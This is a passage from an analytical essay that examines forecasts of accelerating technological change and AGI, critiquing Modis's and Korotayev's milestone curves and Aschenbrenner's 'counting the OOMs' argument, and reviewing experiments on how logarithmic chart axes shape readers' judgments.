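Modis assumed for the sake of argument that the milestones measured something, and asked what they implied about future change. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next one. If all milestones are equally important, a shorter gap means more change. He then fitted two curves to the change per milestone. One grows exponentially with each milestone, and the other rises and falls symmetrically, like the growth rate of a total that follows an S-shaped logistic curve.

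Both curves fit the past about equally well, but they give very different forecasts:

| Next milestones | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2009 | 2033 |
| 2nd | 2015 | 2078 |
| 3rd | 2018 | 2146 |
| 4th | 2020 | 2270 |
| 5th | 2021 | 2515 |

Under the exponential version, a new milestone arrives every six days by 2022, and change becomes infinite within a year. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), Modis reported that none of the five milestones had appeared and that his logistic forecast still stood. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the same approach but counts AI as a new milestone that arrived ten years before the expected 2033. That would be about 2023, a year before Modis reported that none had appeared. The forecasts are hard to score when the same approach can leave out a milestone in one paper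 and count it in another a year later.

Modis also argued that every exponential trend is the early part of an S-curve. In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil repeated that S-curves limit single technologies but not computing as a whole, and he dismissed examples such as car accidents and AIDS cases as irrelevant. He did not respond to the suggestion that the milestones reflect fading memory. Modis's own S-curves have a mixed record. He predicted that internet use in the United States would level off at 72 per cent of the population, but it has since passed 90 per cent.

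The best reply to doubts about the milestones comes from a scholar who shared them. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, compared Modis's list with one that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently. The two men used entirely different sources, and only one event has more or less the same name and date on both lists. Korotayev nevertheless found almost the same formula for each. For Modis's list, the number of milestones per year in year t is

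2.054 / (2029 − t)

In the formula for Panov's data, the constant is 1.886 and the final year is 2027. Both formulas describe hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a definite date, unlike the exponential growth Kurzweil described, which never does. Both have an R² of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

Panov's list makes deliberate selection an unlikely explanation for the line. It does not rule out recency bias, because Russian and Western authors both know more about the recent past. The fit is also less impressive than it sounds, because almost any list with events scattered evenly over eight orders of magnitude would score close to 1. If the next event has already happened, the gap after an event cannot be longer than the time from that event to the present. In Modis's list, the gap is always between about a third and nine-tenths of that time, a spread too small to show much on such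 a wide scale. Panov used a different method and calculated a date of 2004 for the singularity. He had first presented his results in November 2003, so this was almost exactly the date Kelly's argument would predict.

Korotayev's better evidence for real acceleration was world population, which does not depend on anyone's choice of milestones. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that population since the year 1 had followed a similar hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity on 13 November 2026. Growth began to fall below the curve in the early 1970s. Korotayev therefore takes the late-2020s dates as a sign that acceleration is giving way to a slowdown, and does not expect an explosion of technology then.

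## How does counting orders of magnitude arrive at AGI by 2027?

Moravec and Kurzweil charted how much computing a fixed sum of money could buy. Aschenbrenner charted how much computing AI companies had actually used to train their leading models, so his line includes the growth in spending that a price chart leaves out. He published the argument in June 2024 as *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, and called his method "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude).

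Aschenbrenner based his count on three OpenAI language models: GPT-2 (2019), GPT-3 (2020) and GPT-4 (2023). A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text, and can then answer questions, write essays or program. He measured the increase from each model to the next in "effective compute", which is the compute used in training multiplied by the estimated gain from better algorithms. If a new training method gets the same results with a tenth of the operations, it adds one order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute, even if the company buys no new chips.

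### Six premises

Aschenbrenner did not number his premises, but the argument needs these six:

1. The compute that goes into training the leading models grows by about 0.5 OOM a year.
2. Better algorithms add about another 0.5 OOM a year.
3. "Unhobbling" adds gains of roughly similar size. This is his word for changes such as tools, step-by-step reasoning and agent software, which bring out abilities a trained model already has.
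4. Each OOM of effective compute makes models reliably better.
5. Between GPT-2 and GPT-4, models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler.
6. Another jump of the same size will happen by the end of 2027, and it will produce a system that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

Aschenbrenner uses the growth rates of compute and algorithms to estimate how many orders of magnitude to expect. He translates these into abilities by claiming that models improve reliably with each order of magnitude and by comparing them with schoolchildren, a comparison he admitted was "highly imperfect". He relies on unhobbling to turn a clever chatbot into something that can do a job.

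His target also shifts a little. He wrote that the systems of 2027 would automate the work of an AI researcher and also nearly every job that people can do remotely. The second claim is much larger, and an argument for the first does not establish it.

### Adding up the OOMs

For the past, Aschenbrenner took estimates of training compute from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

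| Model | Estimated training compute (operations) | Growth over the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 4 × 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | about 2 OOMs |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | about 1.5–2 OOMs |

Together the two steps make 3.5 to 4 OOMs, or a factor of roughly 3,000 to 10,000. To this he added 1 to 2 OOMs for better algorithms. He then made the same count for the years after GPT-4:

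| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | Best guess to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs | not stated |
| Algorithms | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs | 2 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs | about 5 OOMs |
| Unhobbling | from raw model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent | no number |

His best guess, a factor of about 100,000, is higher than the yearly rates he quoted imply. Half an OOM a year from compute and half from algorithms add up to 4 OOMs in four years, a factor of 10,000. That is also less than 4.5 OOMs, his low estimate for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so at those rates the next four years would not repeat the last four.

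The missing OOM comes from compute, for which the headline uses the more ambitious of Aschenbrenner's two figures. His best guess for algorithms is 2 OOMs, exactly what the yearly rate gives, so a total of 5 requires 3 OOMs of compute. He thought 2 OOMs of compute "very likely" by the end of 2027, with a cluster that costs tens of billions of dollars. He called 3 OOMs, with a cluster that costs over $100 billion, only "plausible".

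This is more reasonable than it looks, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, which is 4.8 years before the end of 2027, not four. At 1 OOM a year, that gives 4.8 OOMs. In a later chapter, *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner started his count in August 2022, when OpenAI finished training the model. That leaves 5.3 years to the end of 2027, or about 5.3 OOMs at the same rate. His table in that chapter reaches 2 OOMs of extra compute in about 2026 and 3 in about 2028.

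His rate for compute was also somewhat low. In *Training compute of frontier AI models*, Epoch AI recommended a figure of 4 to 5 times a year, or 0.6 to 0.7 OOMs. Over 4.8 years this comes to between 2.9 and 3.4 OOMs, so 3 OOMs is close to the historical trend. A total of 5 OOMs is a fair reading of the trends if one allows nearly five years for the jump, compared with four for the previous one.

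The two jumps would still differ in their mix of compute and algorithms. Almost 2 of the OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4 came in a single year, when OpenAI went from a small experiment to filling a data centre. Aschenbrenner called this an unusual overhang and did not expect it to recur. Compute supplied at least two-thirds of the OOMs in that earlier jump, but it supplies only 3 of the 5 in his best guess for 2027 and 2 of the 4 that his yearly rates give. His forecast therefore depends more on algorithmic progress, which is harder to measure.

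His full range of 3 to 6 OOMs runs from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 1,000,000. He illustrated his best guess by supposing that GPT-4 took three months to train, and calculated that a leading company could train an equally good model in about a minute in 2027. The starting point is sound, since the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis put the training run at 90 to 100 days. The same calculation for other values in the range gives very different answers:

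| OOMs gained by the end of 2027 | Factor | Time to train a model as good as GPT-4 | Compared with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 2 hours 10 minutes | well below the low estimate |
| 4 | 10,000 | 13 minutes | just below the low estimate |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1.3 minutes | within the range |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 8 seconds | equal to the high estimate |

At the bottom of the range, the equal jump does not happen by 2027. If effective compute grew by 3 OOMs between March 2023 and the end of 2027 and continued at that pace, it would complete a 4.5-OOM jump in mid-2030 and a 6-OOM jump in late 2032.

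### What he could measure and what he had to infer

Of the three inputs, training compute comes closest to being measured. Outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, which could together perform at most 6.28 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed, they would have performed about 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days. SemiAnalysis estimates that the actual run used 2.15 × 10²⁵, which implies that the chips worked at about 40 per cent of their peak speed. Epoch AI estimated nearly the same total, 2 × 10²⁵.

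The growth rate is less certain than any single estimate, but it roughly matches the increase from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI extended a line from GPT-3 to GPT-4's release date. Growth of 4 times a year gave 10²⁵ operations, half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, and growth of 5 times a year gave 3 × 10²⁵. However, Epoch chose those rates with GPT-4 already in its data. When it used only models from before GPT-3, it got growth rates between about 3 and 7 times a year, depending on which models it counted.

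Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency in this way. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, inferred it from the published results of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. Each result is a "loss", a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word in a standard text. They fitted an equation of this form:

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

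L is the loss, N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training text and t is the year. The fractions describe how the loss falls as developers use bigger models and more text. The exponential terms describe how it falls over time when N and D stay the same, which the researchers attribute to better algorithms. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the yearly gains in effective model size and effective amount of text combine into a yearly gain in effective compute.

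On this basis, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is 0.45 OOM a year, with a range of 0.26 to 0.72. Over four years, the range is 1.0 to 2.9 OOMs, close to the 1 to 3 that Aschenbrenner allowed for algorithms. An earlier study of image recognition, which he considered the best data available, found a halving time of 9 months, or 0.4 OOM a year. He rounded both algorithmic rates up to 0.5 and the rate for compute down, so the errors roughly cancel.

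The equation assumes a constant rate of progress, so fitting it to the data can estimate the slope of a straight line but does not show that algorithms improved along one. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 variants, including some in which the exponents changed over time. Several of these predicted results withheld from the fitting about as well as the preferred version, so the data cannot show what shape the progress took.

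Later work suggests that algorithmic progress was not smooth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains, in logarithmic terms and at the scale of 2023 models, to the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training text. The Transformer dates from 2017, before GPT-2, where Aschenbrenner's count begins. If this finding is right, the average rate since 2012 includes a large gain from before his count, and developers would need another discovery of that kind to sustain that rate. He mentioned such a breakthrough only as a possibility at the high end of his range.

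He had less evidence for the years between GPT-2 and GPT-4, because the leading companies had stopped publishing their methods, so he reasoned partly from prices. OpenAI charged about the same for GPT-4 at its release as it had for GPT-3, although GPT-4 was far better. From this he estimated that perhaps half of the gain in effective compute between the two models came from algorithms. He called this calculation "very naive".

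The claim that each OOM of effective compute makes models better is also partly circular. An algorithmic improvement counts as an OOM only if it improves results as much as ten times the compute would, so for algorithms the claim is true by definition. For physical compute the claim is empirical, and experiments support it well. Aschenbrenner cited a consistent trend over more than 15 OOMs of effective compute. That trend is clearest for the loss, and he wrote in a footnote that seeing it in other test scores is usually a matter of finding "the right log-log graph".

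### The step that the main chart leaves out

Unhobbling is the hardest input to measure. Aschenbrenner's examples include training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, getting it to reason step by step, letting it browse the web or run code, and linking several copies so that one plans while another criticises. The best direct evidence that such changes matter comes from METR, which evaluates AI models. He reported that the raw GPT-4 model succeeded 5 per cent of the time on METR's agent tasks. The version OpenAI released succeeded 20 per cent of the time, and later additions brought the same underlying model to nearly 40 per cent.

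To express such gains in OOMs, he cited a survey by Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which found improvements equivalent to 5 to 30 times more compute on many tests. The survey estimated the "compute-equivalent gain" of an enhancement, meaning how many times more training compute a model without it would need to match the score of a model with it. For example, Toolformer, a small model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was at least 20.

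The size of the gain depends heavily on the test. For InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues calculated a more than 3,900-fold gain (3.6 OOMs) at following instructions and no gain on many other language tests. They ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. They wrote that nobody knew how much the techniques would improve a model when combined. Adding up the techniques' OOMs assumes that each works just as well on a model that already has the others.

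Aschenbrenner accepted that he could not put unhobbling on the same scale as compute and algorithms, and he left it off his main chart. According to the caption, the line shows only the growth of base models, which are models before any unhobbling. Another chart in the PDF edition of *Situational Awareness* (2024), labelled "Rough illustration", combines all three inputs.

This omission matters because his conclusion depends on unhobbling. He expected three changes to turn a chatbot into what he called a "drop-in remote worker". The system would take in a company's documents and conversations as a new employee does. It would use a computer as people do, with email, video calls and ordinary software. It would work on a single problem for weeks instead of minutes.

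He offered a calculation for the last of these. GPT-4 could reason coherently for only a few hundred words or word fragments (tokens), about as much as a person thinks in a few minutes. Several months of thought would take millions of tokens, or 4 OOMs more. In the board game Hex, researchers had found that 1.2 OOMs of extra compute during play could replace 1 OOM of training compute. At that rate, 4 OOMs of extra thinking would replace about 3 OOMs of training compute, roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Aschenbrenner presented this as a conditional, and he had no evidence that a rate found in Hex would apply to months of research. He was still right to ask what a model could do with more time to think, which a chart of training compute does not show.

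He also thought that a remote worker might need a base model only somewhat better than GPT-4. If so, AGI by his definition could arrive well before 2027. He considered the opposite case too, in which base models improve on schedule but unhobbling adds less than expected, and companies get "expert chatbots" instead of coworkers. People could then still be doing the job of an AI researcher even if the line on the main chart continued exactly as he drew it.

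### The data wall and the error bars

Aschenbrenner's most serious caveat is the limited supply of training text. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, holds over 100 trillion, but removing duplicates leaves about 30 trillion. Developers can train on the same text more than once, though he cited research in which the benefit almost vanished after 16 passes.

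By his own figures, this quickly becomes a problem. Under a scaling rule he uses elsewhere in the chapter, developers should increase the amount of text by half as many OOMs as the compute. If a model needed 15 trillion tokens, a successor with 3 OOMs more compute would need about 470 trillion, roughly 15 times what is left of Common Crawl after removing duplicates.

If text ran short, companies could still build larger clusters, and compute would stay on its trend line while each new OOM produced less and less improvement. Aschenbrenner wrote that without a new approach, progress would plateau "despite the massive investments", and he thought there was "a very real chance" of this.

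He expected companies to find a way round the problem, for three reasons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had said that running out of data would probably not block progress. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had first imitated human games and then become superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. And a student learns more from a mathematics textbook by working through the problems than by skimming it, while language models in training do something closer to skimming. The student comparison is a good reason to think that models could learn more from the same text. Amodei's opinion carries less weight, since his company's investors were paying for larger models. AlphaGo had the advantage of playing a game with a definite winner, and most kinds of work have no equivalent.

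The chapter lists other ways its forecast could be wrong. Decade-long trends might break, or a breakthrough might bring AGI sooner than 2027. It states that "the error bars are large" but gives no probability, and its wording varies from "strikingly plausible" to "we are on course for AGI by 2027". A reader can find support for a one-in-four chance or for something close to a firm prediction.

### Uncertainty over OOMs, not years

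In an addendum titled "It's this decade or bust", Aschenbrenner wrote that he used to think it a mistake to concentrate the probability of AGI on the current decade, because nobody knows what AGI requires. He came to believe that this uncertainty should apply to the number of OOMs needed, not the number of years. He estimated that effective compute would grow by more than 10 OOMs during the 2020s, whereas Moore's law at its best had delivered 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade. If AGI could require any number of OOMs, it is most likely to arrive while effective compute is growing fastest.

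He expected them to slow down after the early 2030s, because the current pace depends on gains they can make only once:

- **Spending.** He priced the cluster that trained GPT-4 at about $500 million and thought that $100 billion to $1 trillion was close to the limit of what anyone could afford. That leaves between 2.3 and 3.3 OOMs. Afterwards spending could grow only about as fast as the economy, and at 2 per cent a year the next OOM would take 116 years.
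- **Hardware.** Chip makers had gained a lot by designing chips specifically for AI and by using less precise arithmetic. He expected them to have exhausted most of these gains by 2030.
- **Algorithms.** Research would slow once most of the talented people who might do it were already doing it. He considered this the least certain part of the forecast.

Longer training runs have provided another one-time gain. In *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2020 to them, and considers runs of much more than a year unlikely. The demand for electricity could also make the slowdown come sooner. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if the observed trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts, as much as nine nuclear reactors produce.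 Aschenbrenner's table of clusters lists one drawing 10 gigawatts in about 2028 and one drawing 100 gigawatts in about 2030.

In a hypothetical example of the argument, a forecaster is sure that AGI needs between 0 and 20 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute than GPT-4, and considers every value in that range equally likely. She expects effective compute to grow by 1 OOM a year from 2024 to 2031 and by a quarter of an OOM a year after that.

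| Period | OOMs gained | Chance of AGI in each year | Chance of AGI in the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2031 | 8 | 5% | 40% |
| 2032–2079 | 12 | 1.25% | 60% |

If she had spread her uncertainty evenly over the same 56 years, she would have given AGI only a 14 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2031. Her median date, by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, is the end of 2039, but each year before 2032 is four times as likely as any later year. Aschenbrenner also distinguished the median from the most likely year. He accepted that people could reasonably disagree about the median and insisted only that the single most likely year falls late in this decade.

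The reasoning is sound if AGI requires only more effective compute. However, the range of 0 to 20 OOMs is a guess, and it cannot be improved by charting past growth. AGI might also require an idea that more effective compute would not help anyone find. If the forecaster gives that possibility a probability of 40 per cent, and counts none of it towards AGI by 2031 because she cannot date the idea's arrival, her probability of AGI by 2031 falls from 40 to 24 per cent.

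If the decade ends without AGI, the same argument implies a much later date for it. A forecaster who reaches the end of 2031 without AGI knows that it needs more than 8 additional OOMs, and each further one takes four years. Her estimated chance of AGI in the coming year drops from about 8 per cent at the start of 2031 to 2 per cent at the end, and her median date moves from 2039 to 2055. Aschenbrenner called this period a "slow slog" and wrote that AGI "might be a long way out" if the scale-up of the next five to ten years did not produce it. Anyone who accepts his reasoning therefore cannot respond to each missed date by moving the forecast back a year.

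## What makes these charts persuasive?

Aschenbrenner's argument for AGI by 2027 rests on six premises, and a careful reader could dispute any of them. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, a summary for general readers, opened its list of ten takeaways with much simpler advice, "Trust the trendlines". Charts like his make that advice easy to follow, partly because of how their makers draw and describe them and partly because of how people perceive exponential growth.

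### The devices

A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold increase the same height, however large the amounts involved. Aschenbrenner's best guess for 2027 is a model trained with a thousand times as much compute as GPT-4, which by his own estimates would require a cluster that costs over 200 times as much. On the chart, this increase takes up less height than the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so a reader could easily suppose that it is also easier to achieve.

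The forecast also looks much like the data. On Aschenbrenner's main chart, a dotted line continues upward after GPT-4 at a similar slope. More than half of the almost nine years from GPT-2 to the end of 2027 is forecast, and the rest is based on only three models. The boundary between data and forecast is even harder to see on Kurzweil's chart of computing power to 2100, because one smooth curve runs through two centuries, though his measurements cover only the first.

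Familiar labels help make these charts persuasive, because few readers have any sense of what 10²⁵ operations can do. Aschenbrenner's chart puts a preschooler beside GPT-2, an elementary-school pupil beside GPT-3 and a smart high-schooler beside GPT-4. Further up is an automated AI researcher, with a question mark. The labels follow the order in which a child grows up, whether or not they are accurate measurements. Readers know that work follows school, so they can accept the last label as the natural next stage without asking how anyone decided where to put it. Kurzweil uses insect, mouse and human brains in the same way, with evolution in place of schooling.

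The wording around the chart matters too. Aschenbrenner wrote that his claim doesn't require believing in science fiction, and that "it just requires believing in straight lines on a graph." This makes the forecast sound like the cautious option, because anyone who disagrees seems to be predicting that a line which has held for years will break in the next three. But the forecast also needs premises that are not lines on any graph, such as the premise that a chatbot can be turned into a remote worker.

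Finally, readers who agree with the essay can count themselves among a small, far-sighted group. Aschenbrenner wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco and the AI laboratories, understood what was about to happen, and that he was one of them. The claim also explains disagreement in advance, because it implies that doubters haven't noticed yet. Aschenbrenner supported it with the record of sceptics who said deep learning would never do something and were soon proved wrong. That record is evidence about the trend, but it doesn't show that the few hundred are right about where the trend leads.

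### How readers took the essay

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who knew Aschenbrenner from OpenAI, called the essay "one of the most extraordinary documents I've ever read". He thought most people judged AI by what current models could not yet do. He preferred to compare the present with five years earlier and project the difference five years ahead, which is the same extrapolation the dotted line shows. He also wrote that Aschenbrenner had foreseen the Covid lockdowns and the AI boom before most people did, and had apparently made a lot of money as a result. Aaronson acknowledged that he was a friend and said he did not know how the predictions would look in 2030.

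His readers were divided. One wrote that he already agreed with the trendlines but had stopped reading the essay at the passage about the few hundred people, because he thought tens of thousands could reach the same conclusions from public data. He resumed on Aaronson's recommendation, read a little over half, and found it "very compelling", though he still rejected that passage. Another was amused that the essay moves from trusting an exponential trend to "this decade or bust", which implies that the trend will run into limits. A third compared it with the old promise that nuclear power would make electricity too cheap to meter. Aaronson replied that nuclear weapons had transformed the world, as the people who speculated about them had expected.

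A few comments on one blog cannot show what persuades people in general, but they suggest that the devices can work against each other, because the claim of special insight nearly put off a reader whom the trendlines had already persuaded. Axios ended with a "reality check", noting that Aschenbrenner invests in AI and that most experts did not expect AGI to develop out of the language models of the time.

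### People underestimate exponential growth

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people extend a growing series. They have repeatedly found an "exponential growth bias", a tendency to expect a quantity to keep growing by the same amount when it is multiplying by the same factor. If a quantity goes from 100 to 200 to 400, someone who adds 200 each time expects it to reach 1,400 after five more steps, but if it keeps doubling it will reach 12,800.

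Knowing some mathematics may not help much. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) reports that Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975) found the bias no weaker among people with more mathematical training or more experience of growth processes. But Ciccione and colleagues (2022) found that people who knew more mathematics underestimated less.

Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, showed 266 online workers charts of total COVID-19 cases in the United States, Singapore, Japan and Poland, and asked them to predict the totals one, three, five and ten days ahead. Of these predictions, 77 per cent were too low. Because real outbreaks can change course, Ryan and Evers also showed 403 people charts for an invented country whose cases followed an exact exponential function, and 72 per cent of those predictions were too low. Both percentages combine predictions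 from people who saw a linear axis and people who saw a logarithmic one.

### What a logarithmic axis does to the reader

Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known experiment on the choice of axis, reported in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*. They showed 2,074 US residents a chart of the country's COVID-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020. About half the participants saw a linear chart and the rest saw a logarithmic one. They were then asked in which of two weeks the number of deaths had increased more, and were asked a similar question about an invented infection.

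The Lithuanian study included a wider range of questions. It used made-up daily case numbers for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic. Its 95 participants were students of foreign languages or computer science.

| Experiment | Question | Correct on the linear chart | Correct on the logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romano and colleagues | In which week did COVID-19 deaths increase more? | 84% | 41% |
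| Romano and colleagues | A similar question about the invented infection | 92% | 10% |
| *Is my visualization better than yours?* | How many new cases did Spain have on day 6? | 86% | 42% |
| *Is my visualization better than yours?* | When did Spain's daily cases increase more? | 95% | 42% |
| *Is my visualization better than yours?* | How did the gap between two countries change? | 93% | 54% |
| *Is my visualization better than yours?* | Will Czech cases grow like Spain's or Finland's? | 60% | 96% |

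(The percentages for the invented infection follow from the coefficients of the regression that Romano and colleagues published.)

The first five questions asked people to read amounts off the chart. People who saw the logarithmic axis did far worse, and many of them read it as an ordinary one. Spain's point on day 6 lay halfway between the marks for 100 and 1,000, which means about 300 on a logarithmic axis, but a common wrong answer was 500. The computer scientists gave that answer more often than the language students (62 per cent against 31), although the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

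The result reverses on the last question, which is about what will happen next. On the logarithmic chart, the Czech line ran parallel to Spain's, a little later, so people only had to extend it by eye. On the linear chart, the early part of the Czech outbreak looked flat, like Finland's much smaller one.

The students also estimated the number of Czech cases on day 10. The right answer was 640. Those with the logarithmic chart guessed too high, while those with the linear chart guessed too low, averaging 282 among the language students and 414 among the computer scientists.

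*The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, an article by Romano and colleagues for the London School of Economics, reports a similar finding. Asked to predict total deaths a week later, people who saw the linear chart gave an average of 63,429, and people who saw the logarithmic chart gave 71,250. The true figure was 54,256. People who saw the logarithmic chart were nevertheless slightly less worried about the health crisis.

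A misread axis could produce that combination. Kevin Drum, who had extended Kurzweil's milestones line, pointed out in Mother Jones' *Chart Trivia* (2020) that most people do not realise that the stretch from 10,000 to 100,000 is logarithmic too. The last point on the chart stood at 39,014 deaths, about 59 per cent of the way up that stretch. A reader who thought the stretch was evenly spaced would have read the point as about 63,000, added another week of deaths, and overestimated the total without expecting faster growth.

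Romano and colleagues suggested that their logarithmic curve reassured people because it was flattening and looked like a plateau. They could not test this, and the effect on worry was weak. It was not statistically significant at the usual threshold without controls for people's other characteristics. The flattening was also real, because the percentage growth rate of deaths was falling by then, so some of the people who worried less may have read the chart correctly.

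Ryan and Evers provide stronger evidence that a logarithmic axis makes growth look tamer. They had 265 people rate the pandemic on seven-point scales:

| Average rating out of 7 | Linear chart | Logarithmic chart |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of growth | 5.30 | 4.48 |
| Danger | 5.85 | 5.67 |
| Need for a strong policy response | 5.42 | 5.16 |

The axis clearly affected how fast the growth seemed, but only slightly affected how dangerous it seemed. Larger experiments with 891 and 739 people found differences in the same direction. In the second, some participants first watched a video of under two minutes explaining logarithmic scales, which reduced the effect but did not remove it.

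Ryan and Evers also compared countries whose logarithmic curves were still roughly straight with countries whose curves had begun to bend. This distinction matters for AI because the lines on its charts are straight. The logarithmic axis lowered ratings of growth by about the same amount in both groups, so a visible plateau cannot fully explain the lower ratings.

Their evidence about accuracy is weaker. They reported that people make worse predictions from a logarithmic chart, but the tests they had registered in advance showed no significant difference. The reported effect comes from an analysis they chose afterwards because they thought the planned one handled extreme answers badly. The axis also made no significant difference when 384 people ranked three countries by how soon each country's cases would double, though one would expect the logarithmic chart to help with that task.

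Not every study found that a chart's scale affects attitudes. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, found that Canadians supported confinement equally whether they saw a logarithmic or a linear chart.

People who are familiar with logarithmic charts can still misread them. Irving Fisher wrote of the logarithmic scale in 1917 that "when one is once accustomed to it, it never misleads". Romano and colleagues quote him and reply that even specialists do not get used to it. They cite Menge and colleagues (2018), who found that professional ecologists interpreted graphs more accurately with linear axes than with logarithmic ones.

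### From disease charts to AI charts

If logarithmic axes make growth look slower to most people, charts of AI progress probably persuade largely because the line is regular and extends to a familiar label, not because the growth looks dramatic. This is an inference, since all these experiments used charts of a disease, and none marked the level of a human brain or an automated researcher at the top of the axis.

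The Lithuanian results give the inference some support. To get a date from Aschenbrenner's chart, a reader extends a straight line by eye until it reaches a label. This task is very similar to the question about Spain and Finland, which did not require reading the axis and which 96 per cent of the students with the logarithmic chart answered correctly. The same reader may badly misjudge the amounts, as those students did, and come away with the date the line implies but little idea that the last stretch needs a thousand times the compute of GPT-4.

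These charts may also be more persuasive when the points fit the line closely. *Is my visualization better than yours?* reports that Ciccione and colleagues found people overestimated growth on a logarithmic chart when the points followed an exponential curve exactly, but not when the data were noisy. A line through three language models has almost no visible scatter. If the finding carries over, people would extend such a line too steeply, or at least with less doubt than if the points were scattered.

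The inference might not hold for Aschenbrenner's audience. People who read 165 pages about AI are probably more comfortable with orders of magnitude than the average online worker, and he told them explicitly that he expected a gain of about 100,000-fold. A steep straight line may alarm readers who understand the axis more than a curve would. The results for computer scientists and ecologists suggest that fewer readers understand it than one might expect, but neither study tested people who work on AI.

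Researchers could fairly easily test these devices by showing groups of people the same compute data with and without the dotted line, the labels and the logarithmic axis, and asking each group when, if ever, it expects AGI. This would separate the effects of the three devices, which is impossible to do from the essay's reception.

### Why use a logarithmic axis at all?

A logarithmic axis is the standard choice for a quantity that grows by ratios, and Romano and colleagues acknowledge that epidemiology journals and handbooks on data visualisation recommend it for exponential growth. A linear axis would be nearly useless for training compute, because readers couldn't tell whether past growth had been steady. On a linear chart 90 millimetres high with GPT-4 at the top, GPT-3 would be 1.4 millimetres above the baseline and GPT-2 about a fiftieth of a millimetre. If the chart had to reach Aschenbrenner's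 2027 figure, GPT-4 would be less than a tenth of a millimetre above the baseline.

A logarithmic axis is also fairer to sceptics, because the line bends as soon as the growth rate falls. On a linear chart, the increases can keep getting larger while the growth rate falls, as Wyler's Swiss figures showed. A linear chart would therefore better suit someone who wanted to alarm the public about AI and hide any slowdown.

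A logarithmic axis can also correct the exponential growth bias. Hutzler and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that at growth rates of around 31 per cent, people anticipated an epidemic's course more accurately from a logarithmic chart than from a linear one. Changing the range of the vertical axis affected predictions made from the linear chart but not those made from the logarithmic chart. A person who dismisses a forecast of AI progress because the growth feels impossibly fast may be making the mistake that a logarithmic chart helps to prevent.

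The experiments that favour linear charts have limits too. Romano and colleagues asked mainly about changes over a week or two, which are easy to see on a linear chart, and their logarithmic chart had no marks between 10,000 and 100,000. When a reader raised this, they agreed that other questions or a different logarithmic chart might have given a different result. They still advised newspapers and governments to use linear charts, or at least to show both. Calling Bullshit's *Proportional Ink and Logarithmic Scales* accepts logarithmic graphs in scientific papers but recommends against them in most popular media, since readers need practice to interpret them. In 1917 Wyler asked for both charts side by side, and that still seems the best advice for AI, because a reader could take the growth rate from the logarithmic chart and the size of the next step from the linear one.

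These experiments also differ from a forecast of AGI because the right answer is known. When researchers invent an outbreak from an exponential function, any estimate below the curve is an error. People who expect AI to fall below Aschenbrenner's line may be underestimating exponential growth, or they may have reasons to think that growth will slow. A logarithmic axis helps with the first problem by showing where the line leads if the rate holds. Whether the rate will hold depends on money, chips, data and research, and people who read the chart correctly can still disagree about those.

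## How much uncertainty does the line hide?

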